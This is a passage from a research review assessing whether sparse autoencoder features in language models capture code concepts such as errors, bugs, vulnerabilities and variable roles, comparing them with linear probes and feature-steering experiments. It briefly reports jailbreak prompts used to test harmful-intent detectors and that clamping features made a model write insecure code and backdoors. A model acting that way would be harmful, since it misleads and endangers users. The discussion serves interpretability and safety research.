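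Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, a measure that doesn't depend on the base rate or on a cut-off. With this many test problems, the sampling error is roughly 0.03, so the features probably carry some information about whether the program will work. A higher cut-off might have made the error-predicting feature more useful for flagging incorrect programs, but an AUROC of 0.6 means it would score an incorrect program higher than a correct one only six times out of ten.

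Tahimic and Cheng also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. The F1 score for detecting errors rose from 0.821 to 0.986 as the temperature went from 0 to 1.4, and they took this as evidence that the detector is robust. But a small model writes much worse code at high temperatures. If 97% of its programs fail, a detector that labels every program incorrect also scores about 0.986.

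### A signal from before the code exists

Even a much higher AUROC would not show that the feature detects errors in code. Tahimic and Cheng measure the feature before the model has written any code, so it can't be responding to a mistake in that code. It could instead reflect how difficult the problem is, how unfamiliar its vocabulary is, how unsure the model is about what to write, or a plan for a faulty solution.

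Suppose the model writes ten programs for one problem, and six pass the tests. The feature has the same strength before all ten, so the proposed alarm can't help a developer choose between them. To find a feature for errors in the code itself, researchers would need to measure activations after the program and compare correct and incorrect answers to the same problem.

Tahimic and Cheng interpreted the error-predicting feature by looking at the tokens it makes more likely. They concluded that the feature is active on anomalies such as null values, because the top tokens are "none" and "None" in several spellings. But the tokens a feature promotes don't show what activates it. A feature that makes `None` more likely might be active when the model is likely to write a function that returns nothing useful. They also took the foreign-language tokens on the list as a sign that the feature mixes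 unrelated meanings, though one of those tokens is a Japanese word for "none".

Other work supports the idea that activations at the end of a prompt contain information about the code to come. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) used probes on these activations to predict whether the generated code would be vulnerable. The average AUROC was 0.753 for vulnerabilities in how a program handles input, such as command injection, and 0.674 for insecure default settings, such as a weak encryption key. The prompt's last token may therefore contain more information than the results for a single SAE feature suggest. However, the probes could also be relying on the kind of task requested.

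Detectors that use the finished program have more information. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, predicted whether MBPP programs by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B were correct. Prompt length did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), which suggests that at least the simplest measure of difficulty explains little on this benchmark. The average probability that the model gave its own tokens reached 0.61, about the same as Tahimic and Cheng's features. A classifier that measures how closely the model's attention connects the program to the prompt reached 0.81. Voronkova and colleagues kept all answers to the same problem on one side of the split between training and test data, so the classifier couldn't do well by memorizing which problems were hard. The comparison with Tahimic and Cheng's results is only rough because the model and prompts differ.

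*On LLMs Internal Representation of Code Correctness* also found that a representation of correctness extracted from four language models ranked code better than the code's probability or the models' stated confidence did.

Controlling for the model's confidence can reduce the confusion between errors and difficulty. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for multiple-choice questions. They measured uncertainty from the probabilities that a model assigned to the four answers, then kept the quarter of questions on which it was most confident and the quarter on which it was least confident. To look for features for incorrectness, they compared confident wrong answers with confident correct ones. To look for features for uncertainty, they compared uncertain correct answers with confident correct ones.

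In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 700 features linked only to uncertainty, 255 linked only to incorrectness and 102 linked to both. Some uncertainty features differed between the groups by more than six standard deviations, but no incorrectness feature differed by as much as 0.8. Switching off the features linked only to incorrectness hardly changed the model's accuracy. The categories also depended on the cutoff Patel and colleagues chose between confident and uncertain. When they split the questions at the median instead, only 7.5% of the features linked only to incorrectness stayed in that category.

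Tahimic and Cheng's comparison doesn't separate error from uncertainty, so their error-predicting feature could well be an uncertainty feature. Patel and colleagues' design would be harder to repeat for code, because a program consists of many tokens and can be written correctly in many ways. Uncertainty about the next token may only mean that the model assigns similar probabilities to several variable names.

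### Bugs in Java functions

Melo and colleagues measured activations on existing code, which avoids the timing problem. They used public SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and three collections of Java functions: 488 real bugs from Defects4J, 90 real bugs from GitBug-Java, and 162 bugs that researchers had inserted into programs from the HumanEval benchmark. Every bug came with a repaired version of the function, so half of the functions in each collection were faulty.

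They ranked the features by mean absolute difference and gave the top ones to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. The best F1 score was 0.89, for Gemma on GitBug-Java. GPT-2 scored 0.76 on Defects4J, and Gemma scored 0.67 on the HumanEval bugs.

A classifier that always answers "buggy" has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced collection. The HumanEval result is no higher, but we can't tell from F1 alone whether its classifier was equally uninformative. A classifier with a precision and recall of 0.67 would have the same F1 and be right two-thirds of the time.

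The 0.89 is well above this baseline, but Melo and colleagues used only 20% of each collection for testing, which for GitBug-Java means 18 bugs, or 36 functions. They also tried every layer and several numbers of features, and they describe no separate validation set for choosing between them. If all 26 layers of Gemma had a true accuracy of 75% and made independent mistakes, the best layer would score about 88% on 36 functions by luck. In practice the layers make similar mistakes, so luck would add less, but the best score from many settings still overstates how well the method would work on new code. The Defects4J result is more convincing because its test set has nearly 200 functions.

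Melo and colleagues say that they split each collection at random into training and test data, but not whether they always kept a faulty function and its repaired version together. Their formula for choosing features runs over pairs in the training data, which suggests that they did. Separating some pairs would probably have lowered the scores, because the classifier would have trained on a near-copy of the test function with the opposite label. Similar bugs from the same project are more likely to have inflated the scores, if they appeared in both the training and test data.

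More importantly, the classifier may have learned surface patterns in the code rather than what makes it buggy. GPT-2 Small is an old model that can barely write Java, so it probably doesn't follow the logic of these functions. Melo and colleagues used layer 0 to analyse which features mattered most. At that layer, each token has gone through only one round of attention and one MLP, so features are much more likely to represent particular tokens and short patterns than what a program does. In Gemma, a few layer-0 features accounted for most of the classifier's decisions. If repairs often add a line such as `if (x != null)`, a feature for `null` would help separate the two sets without representing bugs.

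One example shows how hard it is to tell whether a feature responds to a bug or to the code around it. A faulty function builds a database address and always puts a slash after the port number, even when there is no database name. The repaired version adds the slash only if there is a name. A GPT-2 feature was especially active where the faulty function joins the parts of the address. The bug is there, but the repaired function also joins the parts, so the example doesn't show that the feature responds to the bug.

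Their experiment also doesn't show that the SAE was necessary, because they did not train a random forest on the original activations. They compared their method with classifiers that used word frequencies and with three smaller language models fine-tuned on the same functions. For GitBug-Java, that meant fine-tuning on only about 144 functions, which is very little for models with over 100 million parameters. The F1 of 0.89 therefore shows that information about bugs, or about something correlated with them, can be recovered, but not that the SAE has isolated it.

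Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their features may reflect superficial patterns in the text, as features from random networks can. They tested classifiers on collections other than the one used for training, and found that performance often dropped but did not collapse. This is some evidence that the classifiers do not rely only on cues specific to one collection, but they could still be detecting a habit, such as adding null checks, that carries over to other Java projects.

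### Using the labels to train the SAE

In both studies, the SAE was already fixed when the researchers introduced the labels. Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, instead used the labels during training. They argue that an ordinary SAE tends to discard signs of a vulnerability because these are faint and rare, so ignoring them costs little in reconstruction. Their SAE therefore minimises a combined loss:

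loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty + γ × classification error

The classification error comes from a linear classifier that uses the SAE's features to predict whether a function is vulnerable. Training can keep a feature that helps this classifier even if it barely improves the reconstruction. Shan and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each layer, using that layer's activation at the last token of the code.

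Shan and colleagues tested the method with four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on data closer to real use than a balanced collection. The test set of BigVul, a collection of C and C++ functions, has 17 safe functions for each vulnerable one. PrimeVul, a similar collection, has 44 for each. PreciseBugs covers 13 programming languages, and they tested only on code from after January 2023 to make it less likely that the models had already seen the examples.

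With CodeLlama 7B, the MCC was 0.79 on BigVul, compared with 0.39 for a linear classifier on the original activations. On PrimeVul it was 0.24, compared with 0.15. The best MCC on PreciseBugs with any of the models was 0.12. Shan and colleagues attribute the drop to vulnerabilities that the language models had not learned about. Alternatively, the SAE may have learned cues specific to BigVul, even though the researchers tried to remove near-duplicates.

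Unlike the Java experiment, this study compared SAEs with a linear classifier on the model's activations. On BigVul, the classifier on CodeLlama's activations had a precision of 25% and a recall of 77%. An SAE trained without labels had a precision of about 75% but a recall of only 55%. Adding labels to the training raised precision to 82% and recall to 78%. So even the SAE trained without labels seems to have made vulnerable functions easier to pick out.

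However, part of the difference may come from the cut-off. Shan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of safe and vulnerable functions in BigVul and PrimeVul, then tested on sets where vulnerable ones were rare. A classifier trained this way can flag too many functions. On PrimeVul, linear classifiers on CodeLlama and Mistral had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of vulnerable and safe functions identified correctly) of 73% and 75%, compared with about 64% for two of the label-trained SAEs. The SAEs flagged fewer functions and were more often right when they did, but they missed more vulnerabilities. A higher cut-off for the linear classifiers might have narrowed the gap in MCC, and reporting AUROC would have helped to show whether the cut-off was responsible.

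Shan and colleagues kept only the features that were active on vulnerable functions but not on safe ones, and added them in order of strength. About 220 features were enough to reach 95% of the best performance. That is less than 1% of the dictionary, but far more than the one feature that would be enough if it isolated the concept "vulnerable". Some of the 220 may represent particular kinds of flaw, though the classification results don't show whether any single feature does.

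Using labels to train an SAE to separate vulnerable code from safe code makes it a better tool for finding vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence about how the language model organises what it knows. The SAE will form features that separate the two whenever the activations contain enough information. By contrast, if an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations has a feature for buffer overflows, that feature was useful for describing the model's activations in general.

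### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, chose features without comparing labelled sets. They studied models that translate English requests into database queries in SQL. They created simple tasks of increasing difficulty, from selecting columns to sorting, calculating totals, filtering rows and joining tables. They fine-tuned models with 33 million to 1 billion parameters on these tasks, then trained TopK SAEs with 16 active features per activation on the attention and MLP outputs of some of the models. The SAEs explained more than 95% of the variance.

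The researchers kept the highest-ranked features, switched off the rest, and checked how similar the model's output was to the original. They added features until the output was similar enough or stopped getting closer. This finds a group of features sufficient for writing the query, whether or not any of them corresponds to a concept such as sorting. A feature that is active on every query would pass this test, but it would score close to zero on a comparison of queries with and without sorting.

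In the next step, which Harrasse and colleagues call "AUC" scoring, they add up the lengths of the chosen features' directions until the sum reaches a set share of the total. They use those features to decide which parts of the model to keep. This scoring is unrelated to the AUROC. Many SAEs fix every direction at length one, in which case the sum is just the number of features.

The parts they kept in the smallest model reproduced 81% to 88% of its accuracy in three of the main tests. But in two of those tests they kept every MLP neuron in the first of the model's two layers, so the selection wasn't very specific. Their dataset would also suit a contrastive search. Because they generated the queries automatically, they could compare requests that differ only in whether they ask for sorted results, to find a feature that is active on one version but not the other.

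## Evidence from controlled edits and from simpler probes

Researchers can change one property of a program, leave the rest alone, and check whether the feature's strength changes. This can rule out more of the explanations that a comparison of labelled code leaves open, but it requires a definition of the concept precise enough to tell which edits remove it.

Researchers also need to compare the SAE with simpler methods. A probe on the original activations might detect the same concept better, and a classifier given only the program's text might match the SAE.

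### Labels from outside the model

If a researcher names a feature "loop counter" after reading the examples that activate it most strongly, and then counts whatever activates it as a loop counter, the label cannot turn out to be wrong. A milder version of this problem arises when another language model supplies the labels, because models trained on similar text may confuse the same things.

Variable roles avoid this circularity because they predate language models that write code. *Visualizing Roles of Variables to Novice Programmers* (Sajaniemi, 2002) analyses every variable in 109 programs from three Pascal textbooks. It defines a variable's role by the sequence of values the variable takes and how those values depend on other variables, not by its name, its type or what the program does with it. In one example, a short program contains the comparison `some_variable > 0` twice. One comparison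 checks whether the user has typed a valid number, and the other checks whether a countdown has finished. The two variables have different roles because one holds the latest input and the other goes through predictable values.

Nine roles covered all but 1.1% of the variables in these books. Vasson and colleagues use a later version with eleven, which adds the walker and the container:

| Role | What the variable does | Example |
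|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Keeps its first value | `limit = 4` |
| Stepper | Goes through predictable values | `i += 1` |
| Walker | Moves through a data structure | `node = node.next` |
| Follower | Copies another changing variable, often its previous value | `prev = node` |
| Most-recent holder | Holds the latest value | `line = read()` |
| Most-wanted holder | Holds the best value so far | `best = max(best, x)` |
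| Gatherer | Accumulates values | `total += x` |
| One-way flag | Switches between two values at most once | `found = True` |
| Temporary | Holds a value briefly | `tmp = a` |
| Container | Stores items that the program adds or removes | `queue.append(x)` |
| Organizer | Stores items that the program only reorders | `items.sort()` |

To label variables at scale, Vasson and colleagues wrote a rule for each role and applied the rules with Joern, a program analyser. Joern builds a graph of a program's syntax, the order in which its statements can run, and how values pass between them. A variable counts as a most-wanted holder if a comparison inside a loop decides whether a new value replaces its current one, and if its first value and all its other assignments fit this pattern. Joern doesn't run the program, so it also works on single files that would not run on their own.

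The labelled dataset contains 126,926 GitHub files in C, C++, JavaScript, Python and Ruby, with about 3.5 million variables. Of these variables, 1.7 million received at least one role. The fixed-value role accounts for 74% of the labels, while only 1,499 variables are labelled as most-wanted holders and 724 as followers.

### Cues that give the role away

A classifier can often guess a variable's role without following what the variable does. Vasson and colleagues trained one on the code around each variable, with the variable's name hidden. Its average precision, which summarises precision across all cut-offs, averaged 0.49 over the eleven roles, compared with 0.05 for guessing, and was 0.88 for walkers. So a probe that predicts walkers well doesn't by itself show that a model represents anything beyond the local syntax.

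The function `largest` from the start of this report shows how edits can separate the role from its cues. Its variable `best` is a most-wanted holder:

```python
def largest(items):
    best = items[0]
    for x in items:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

| Edit | Role of `best` afterwards | What a score for the role should do | What happens to the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
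| Rename `best` to `v7` | Most-wanted holder | Stay the same | The suggestive name disappears |
| Change `>` to `<` | Most-wanted holder | Stay the same | The name no longer suits a variable that holds the smallest item |
| Delete the `if` line and run `best = x` on every pass | Most-recent holder | Fall | The comparison disappears |
| Keep the comparison, but run `best = x` on every pass | Most-recent holder | Fall | The name and the comparison stay |

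The third edit is the obvious way to remove the role, but it also removes the comparison. A feature that tracks comparisons would become weaker and appear to pass the test. The fourth edit is harder to pass:

```python
    for x in items:
        if x > best:
            print("rising")
        best = x
```

The edited loop still contains `if x > best`, but `best` now holds the previous item instead of the largest one so far. A feature for comparisons would probably stay active, while a feature for tracking the largest item should not.

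### Probes against SAE features

Vasson and colleagues tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using public SAEs at four layers of each. They compared four kinds of predictor:

- a linear probe on the residual stream
- a linear probe on the SAE's copy of the same activation
- a linear probe on 64 SAE features
- a single SAE feature

They ranked the features using training data and chose the single feature using separate validation data, so the test data did not affect the selection.

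The main test uses 4,238 pairs of variables, in every language except Ruby. In each pair, one variable has the role and the other isn't labeled with it. Both come from the same language and are the same kind of variable, such as a parameter or local variable. Where possible, they also have names of similar length and spelling, and similar numbers of loops, branches and calls around them.

In a second test, Vasson and colleagues edited programs to remove the role, which gave 1,698 pairs, each with an original program and its edited version. A predictor is right about a pair if it scores the original higher, and a tie counts as half, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

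| Input to the predictor | AUROC on matched pairs | Accuracy on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.906–0.913 | 0.813–0.877 |
| SAE's copy of the residual stream | 0.857–0.881 | 0.739–0.784 |
| 64 SAE features | 0.853–0.878 | 0.722–0.753 |
| One SAE feature | 0.722–0.782 | 0.622–0.713 |
| Text of the code | 0.740 | 0.750 |
| Name of the variable | 0.602 | 0.500 |

The ranges show how the averages differ between the five models. The AUROCs in the last two rows come from a subset of 1,100 matched pairs, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

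The residual-stream probes score highest on both tests, so variable roles can be recovered from the activations. The text classifier scores much lower, which suggests that the probes rely on more than short strings of characters. No single feature isolates a role nearly as well as the probes do.

Most of the gap between probes on the residual stream and probes on the 64 features comes from the SAE's reconstruction error. On matched pairs, a probe on the full reconstruction scores hardly better than one on 64 features, so using more features would not help much. The loss is greater on the edited pairs, where probes on the reconstruction score 4 to 12 percentage points below probes on the original activation. The part of the activation missing from the reconstruction therefore seems to contain some of the information that distinguishes a working most-wanted holder from a broken one.

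On these edits, the SAE-based predictors perform about as well as the text classifier, which has no access to the model. The text classifier scores 0.750, higher than any of the averages for single features. One likely reason is that many edits leave clues in the text. In one published example, changing `total += result` to `total = result` turns a gatherer into a most-recent holder. A classifier that associates `+=` with gatherers can rank that pair correctly without representing accumulation. Including more edits that leave such symbols in place, like the fourth one above, would make the test harder for the text classifier.

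Single features did even worse by comparison for the most-wanted holder. On matched pairs, their average precision was 0.75, compared with 0.90 for the text and 0.95 for the residual stream.

### Ranking an edit lower is not rejecting it

Accuracy on edited pairs can overstate a probe's usefulness. Suppose a probe scores the original `best` at 0.9 and the edited one at 0.8, and the cut-off for a most-wanted holder is 0.5. The probe ranks the pair correctly but still wrongly classifies the edited variable as a most-wanted holder.

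With cut-offs chosen on the validation data, the residual-stream probes still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. Their balanced accuracy was only 0.61 to 0.64, which implies that they also assigned that role to at least 90% of the original variables. An edited function keeps its name, its loop and its first assignment, and these are apparently enough to put most scores above the cut-off. The probes had been trained to distinguish the variables in matched pairs, so training put little pressure on them to give the decisive line more weight than the surrounding code.

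Changing names had a much smaller effect. Vasson and colleagues replaced the variable's name with a neutral one in both members of 100 matched pairs per role. The residual-stream probes' AUROC fell by only 0.006 to 0.017, while that of the classifier that had only the name fell from 0.602 to about chance. The probes therefore don't depend much on names such as `best`. Individual decisions were less stable than the averages, and about one in nine variables crossed the cut-off. The edit also left comments and all other names in place, so a comment such as "find the maximum" could still have helped the probes.

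### A feature for extremes

An SAE feature selected for a role can track something other than that role. For example, the feature selected for most-wanted holders in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B was feature 3404, which Neuronpedia labels "highest or lowest extremes". It is active in a loop that looks for the smallest item in an array, on `max(L)`, and on an English sentence about finding the lowest fares.

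The feature for extremes separated most-wanted holders from matched variables fairly well (AUROC 0.848), because code with such a variable tends to be about maxima and minima. But its AUROC for separating the original code from versions with the conditional update removed was 0.474, about the same as guessing. This edit doesn't change what the code appears to be about, so there is little reason to expect the feature to weaken.

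A feature for Boolean values scored even higher on matched one-way flags (0.949) but lower on the edits (0.354). A score this far below 0.5 means the feature tended to be stronger after the edit removed the role. Some edits may have added Boolean values, for instance to switch the flag back, but Vasson and colleagues don't establish the cause.

Both features look convincing on their top examples and do well on labelled comparisons. Only the edits show that they track something broader than the role, so neither isolates it in the sense used earlier.

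### Where the researchers read the activation

Language models process code from left to right, which makes a difference for lines like these:

```python
total += result
total = result
```

If the code before two assignments to `total` is the same, the activation at `total` is also the same. No probe at that position can distinguish a gatherer from a most-recent holder, because the model hasn't yet processed the operator. Vasson and colleagues therefore inserted a line such as `print(total)` after the assignment and recorded the activation at the second `total`.

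The probes' scores depended heavily on the position used. In one of the four layers, residual-stream probes scored 0.495–0.594 on the edits at the variable's original position and 0.856–0.920 at the inserted one. At the end of the assignment, which requires no change to the program, they scored 0.790–0.915. The information is therefore present in ordinary code, and the inserted line only makes it somewhat easier for the probes to detect.

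These results are about code the model has already processed. After the line `best = x`, the activations contain information about how the variable has been used. This doesn't mean they contained the variable's role before the model wrote the line, which a claim about planning would require.

The models' activations also seem to contain more information about variables' roles than the models' answers show. Vasson and colleagues gave several models the definition of a role, eight examples and a function, and asked whether a variable had that role. Gemma 3 12B was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the renaming test, the probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.83 before the names changed. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests used different variables and the probe figure is an average over five models.

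### How good the labels are

To check the analyser's labels, a person labelled 660 variables without seeing its output. For each role, the sample contained 20 variables with that role and 20 without it whose names suggested it. Another 220 variables had no role. The analyser's labels were right 86% of the time, but it found only 68% of the roles that the person found.

The accuracy of the analyser's labels varied a lot between roles. For most-wanted holders, 19 of its 21 labels were right, and it missed none. For most-recent holders, only 14 of its 21 labels were right, and it missed 16 of the 30 that the person found. It also missed 16 of 38 steppers, although nearly all its stepper labels were correct.

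The missed roles matter because a variable without a label can serve as the negative example in a matched pair. If that variable does have the role, a probe that correctly detects it is scored as wrong. Errors can also raise a score, because the analyser's rules cover only certain ways of writing each role, and a probe could do well by learning those patterns instead of the role itself.

Only one person labelled each variable, so nobody knows how often two people would agree. The sample also deliberately overrepresented rare roles and misleading names, so its error rates don't apply to the whole collection. No human checked the edits. Language models reviewed them, given the original label and the proposed change, and accepted 330 of 333 in the final round. This weakens the independence that made variable roles attractive, at least for the edit results.

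The averages also hide differences between programming languages. The residual-stream probes recognised steppers almost perfectly in Python (AUROC 0.972) but much less well in JavaScript (0.682). The gap may reflect the labels, or how people write loops in each language, as much as it reflects the models.

### Simpler probes outside code

SAE features have also performed worse than ordinary probes on concepts unrelated to programming. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

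An SAE's copy of an activation can't contain more information about a concept than the activation itself, so a probe on SAE features should do worse than one on raw activations when there is plenty of training data. It could still do better when data is scarce or unreliable, because a probe on thousands of raw coordinates can easily fit accidents of a small training set, while a probe on a few meaningful features is less able to. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabeled up to half of the examples.

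For most of these tests, they imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final result. On average, it didn't in any of these conditions. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and done slightly worse overall than without SAE probes.

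An earlier experiment at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. It covered one dataset and used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they also used the highest strength, SAE probes won on 19.6% of the datasets instead of 2.2%. But a fair comparison also requires a good way to combine tokens without an SAE. Taking the highest value of each raw coordinate works poorly, since single coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE's share of wins fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern in the project, with early results favouring SAEs until the researchers found a stronger baseline.

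SAE features also transferred badly to new kinds of text. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but it was not active on the French translation, and its AUROC on French prompts fell to 0.64. A feature for loops in Python could fail on another programming language in the same way, so testing it in one language is weak evidence that it represents loops in general. Across eight SAE designs, the newer ones did slightly better on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

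In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result on a safety task, detecting requests with harmful intent. Their test resembles a controlled edit. Some prompts contained a harmful request but asked only how many words it had, so the text looked harmful but the intent was harmless. Other prompts hid a harmful request behind a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safety training. The final test used jailbreaks and harmless tasks that had not appeared in training.

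Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts, as did probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research lower priority, but kept SAEs as one tool among others. They argue that researchers should show a technique works on tasks with good baselines. SAEBench, a suite of tests for SAEs, now includes one such task, removing chosen knowledge from a model.

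Some evidence does favor SAEs over simpler probes. The SAEs that Shan and colleagues trained on vulnerable functions beat a linear classifier on the same model's activations, although a badly placed cut-off may explain part of the difference.

A probe could clearly outperform an SAE at detecting a concept even if the model does not represent that concept as a unit, because a probe can combine many directions. Smith and colleagues point out that their probe may have captured a mixture of concepts related to harmful intent. Similarly, a probe for most-wanted holders might add up evidence of a loop, a comparison and a conditional assignment. If the model has no separate representation of the role, an SAE with no feature for it could be describing the model correctly, even though the probe would be better at detecting the role.

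### What would count as a discovery in code

Peng and colleagues accept most of these negative results but argue in their position paper that the results concern the wrong task. To detect harmful intent or a most-wanted holder, a researcher has to name the concept first, and a simple probe trained on labelled examples is then hard to beat. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. They count even a familiar concept as "unknown" if the researcher didn't know that it was the answer to the question.

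In their main example, the researchers looked for what makes people click on news headlines. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of text, kept the features that predicted clicks, and had a language model describe those features. People rated the resulting hypotheses as more helpful than those from several other methods, including topic models and simply asking a language model.

An unreliable feature does less harm in this kind of search than in a detector. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, they can label headlines for surprise directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE, so it no longer matters if the feature missed half of the surprising headlines.

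Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments challenge part of this argument. One SAE feature led them to suspect that a well-known collection of sentences contained many wrong grammar labels. Another showed that machine-written texts in a dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. An ordinary probe also revealed both problems, but they ran it after the SAE had shown them what to look for. Smith and colleagues also used SAEs to find misleading differences in their data quickly, but thought they could plausibly have found them another way with more time. So the advantage of SAEs may be speed. An SAE also offers many separate candidates, while a single probe gives one direction that mixes everything useful for the task.

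Peng and colleagues give no example from programming, but their argument suggests what one would require. Suppose researchers want to know why a model fails some of the problems in MBPP. They rank the SAE's features by how much they differ between solved and failed problems, and the top examples of one feature all ask for a range that includes its upper limit. Nobody had suspected such ranges in particular. At this point the researchers have a hypothesis, and several checks would decide whether it is a discovery:

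- They write down a definition, and people who don't know the feature's strengths apply it to new problems. The model should fail more often on the problems that fit.
- They change "up to and including 10" to "up to but not including 10", correct the unit tests to match, and run the model again. If the ranges cause the failures, more of the programs should now pass.
- They look for the cause without an SAE, by counting words and by asking a language model to compare solved and failed problems. If these methods also find the ranges, the discovery stands, but the SAE was not necessary.

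Testing the features on new problems is essential because, in a dictionary of 65,536 features, about 66 would pass a test with a one-in-a-thousand false-positive rate even if none were related to failure.

None of the studies of code described so far has taken a hypothesis through all these checks. Feature 3404 is a reasonable candidate. Vasson and colleagues found it while looking for one of Sajaniemi's roles, and it seems to connect the smallest item of an array with the cheapest flight. This grouping is not one of the eleven roles, so someone who only trained probes on those roles would not have found it. The current evidence for the grouping is an automatic label and a few examples. Researchers could label passages of code and prose by whether they are about an extreme value, then test the feature on passages that avoid words such as "lowest" and `max`.

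Confirming a hypothesis about ranges would also establish something different from confirming one about extremes. If the model fails more often on inclusive ranges, that is a fact about its behaviour, whatever the SAE feature represents. The claim that the model groups array minima with cheap flights is about its internal representation, so labelling more text can only partly support it. Even if the labels matched the feature perfectly, we still wouldn't know whether the model uses this grouping when it writes a function like `largest`.

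## Evidence from changing a feature while code is generated

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have the model write the same program twice, once normally and once with the feature made stronger or weaker, and compare the results.

### Four interventions

Suppose a feature has direction *a*, with length one, and strength *z* on the current token. Researchers can change the activation *h* in three ways:

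- Clamping sets the strength to a chosen value *c*: *h*′ = *h* + (*c* − *z*)*a*
- Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction, however active the feature already is: *h*′ = *h* + α*a*
- Ablation switches the feature off, which is the same as clamping it to zero: *h*′ = *h* − *za*

All three formulas leave the SAE's reconstruction error in place. Steering needs only a direction, so it also works with directions that don't come from an SAE.

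Orthogonalization edits the model's weights instead. It changes every matrix *W* whose output goes into the residual stream:

*W*′ = *W* − *aa*ᵀ*W*

The subtracted term is the part of the matrix's output that points along *a*. Once it is removed, the output has no component in that direction at any token, including those in the prompt.

Ablation and orthogonalization can have very different effects. For example, if a token's activation is (2, 0) and contains only a feature with direction (1, 0), then a second feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 0, and ablating it changes nothing. Orthogonalization removes the activation's whole component along (0.6, 0.8), which is 1.2 because the two directions overlap, and leaves (2, 0) − 1.2(0.6, 0.8) = (1.28, −0.96). Overlaps are smaller in a real model, but orthogonalization removes this component at every layer, so it can cause damage where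 the feature is never active.

Steering a feature or clamping it to a high value tests sufficiency, that is, whether the feature can produce the concept in code that would otherwise lack it. Ablation and orthogonalization test necessity, that is, whether the concept disappears when the feature is removed. A negative result in either test is hard to interpret. If absorption has moved part of a concept into other features, the model can keep using the concept after the main feature is removed. Steering a feature for most-wanted holders, the variables that keep the best value found so far, may have no effect on a function that has no loop.

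### Controls

A positive result counts as evidence only if random features from the same layer, at the same strength, have less effect. The layer matters because a vector that is small compared with the activations in one layer may be large compared with those in another. Researchers also need to test several random features, since some do far more damage than others.

Checking the output takes both a parser, to show whether it is still valid code, and unit tests, to show whether it works. A version of `largest` that has lost its conditional update should fail the tests, so failure alone doesn't count against a feature. The most informative result would be a program that still parses and has lost little besides the update.

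Researchers should also choose the strength of the feature change on one set of tasks and measure its effect on another. A run at zero strength should reproduce the normal program exactly. If it doesn't, something in the setup is changing the output.

### Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues clamped their "code error" and addition features to multiples of the highest strength they had observed for each.

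| Feature | Clamped to | Code in the prompt | Normal output | Output when clamped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code error | 3 × maximum | A working `add`, called with 1 and 2 | No error message | A `TypeError` message |
| Code error | −5 × maximum | `add` with the misspelled variable `rihgt` | A `NameError` message | 3 |
| Code error | −5 × maximum | The same, followed by an empty `>>>` line | A `NameError` message | The function again, spelled correctly |
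| Addition | 5 × maximum | `foo(1, 2)`, where `foo` returns `x * y` | 2 | 3 |

The invented error message is false, because Python can add two integers. With the addition feature clamped, Claude also explained that `foo` returns the sum of its arguments. A random change to the model's activations might well produce a wrong number, but it is unlikely to produce both the right answer to a different operation and a matching explanation. These examples are good evidence that the features can change how the model interprets code.

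These experiments are less helpful for choosing between labels. Forcing the "code error" feature up produces an error message and forcing it down prevents one, but we would expect the same from a feature for "an error message is likely to follow". The rewritten function fits "code error" better, because the model corrects the code itself, but Templeton and colleagues say this behaviour is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

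The negative clamps don't test necessity either. These SAEs use ReLU, so a feature's strength is never below zero. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum switches the feature off but also pushes the activation far in the opposite direction, where the model may behave in ways it never normally would. Clamping the feature to zero would test necessity.

These are also individual prompts, so they don't show how often the method works. In three of the four, Claude predicts what existing code will do. It writes code under the intervention only in the example where it rewrites a function. In their review of earlier research, Vasson and colleagues report that clamping other features in the Claude study led the model to write insecure code and backdoors, again in selected examples.

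### Steering Gemma towards correct code

Tahimic and Cheng used feature 11225 from layer 16 to steer Gemma 2 2B on MBPP problems. The feature was active more often before correct programs than before incorrect ones. At a strength of α = 29, steering fixed 4.04% of the programs that had failed their tests and broke 14.66% of those that had passed.

Gemma normally solves 29.9% of these problems, so on 1,000 tasks it would write 299 correct programs and 701 incorrect ones. Steering would then have this effect:

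- Programs fixed: 701 × 0.0404 ≈ 28
- Programs broken: 299 × 0.1466 ≈ 44

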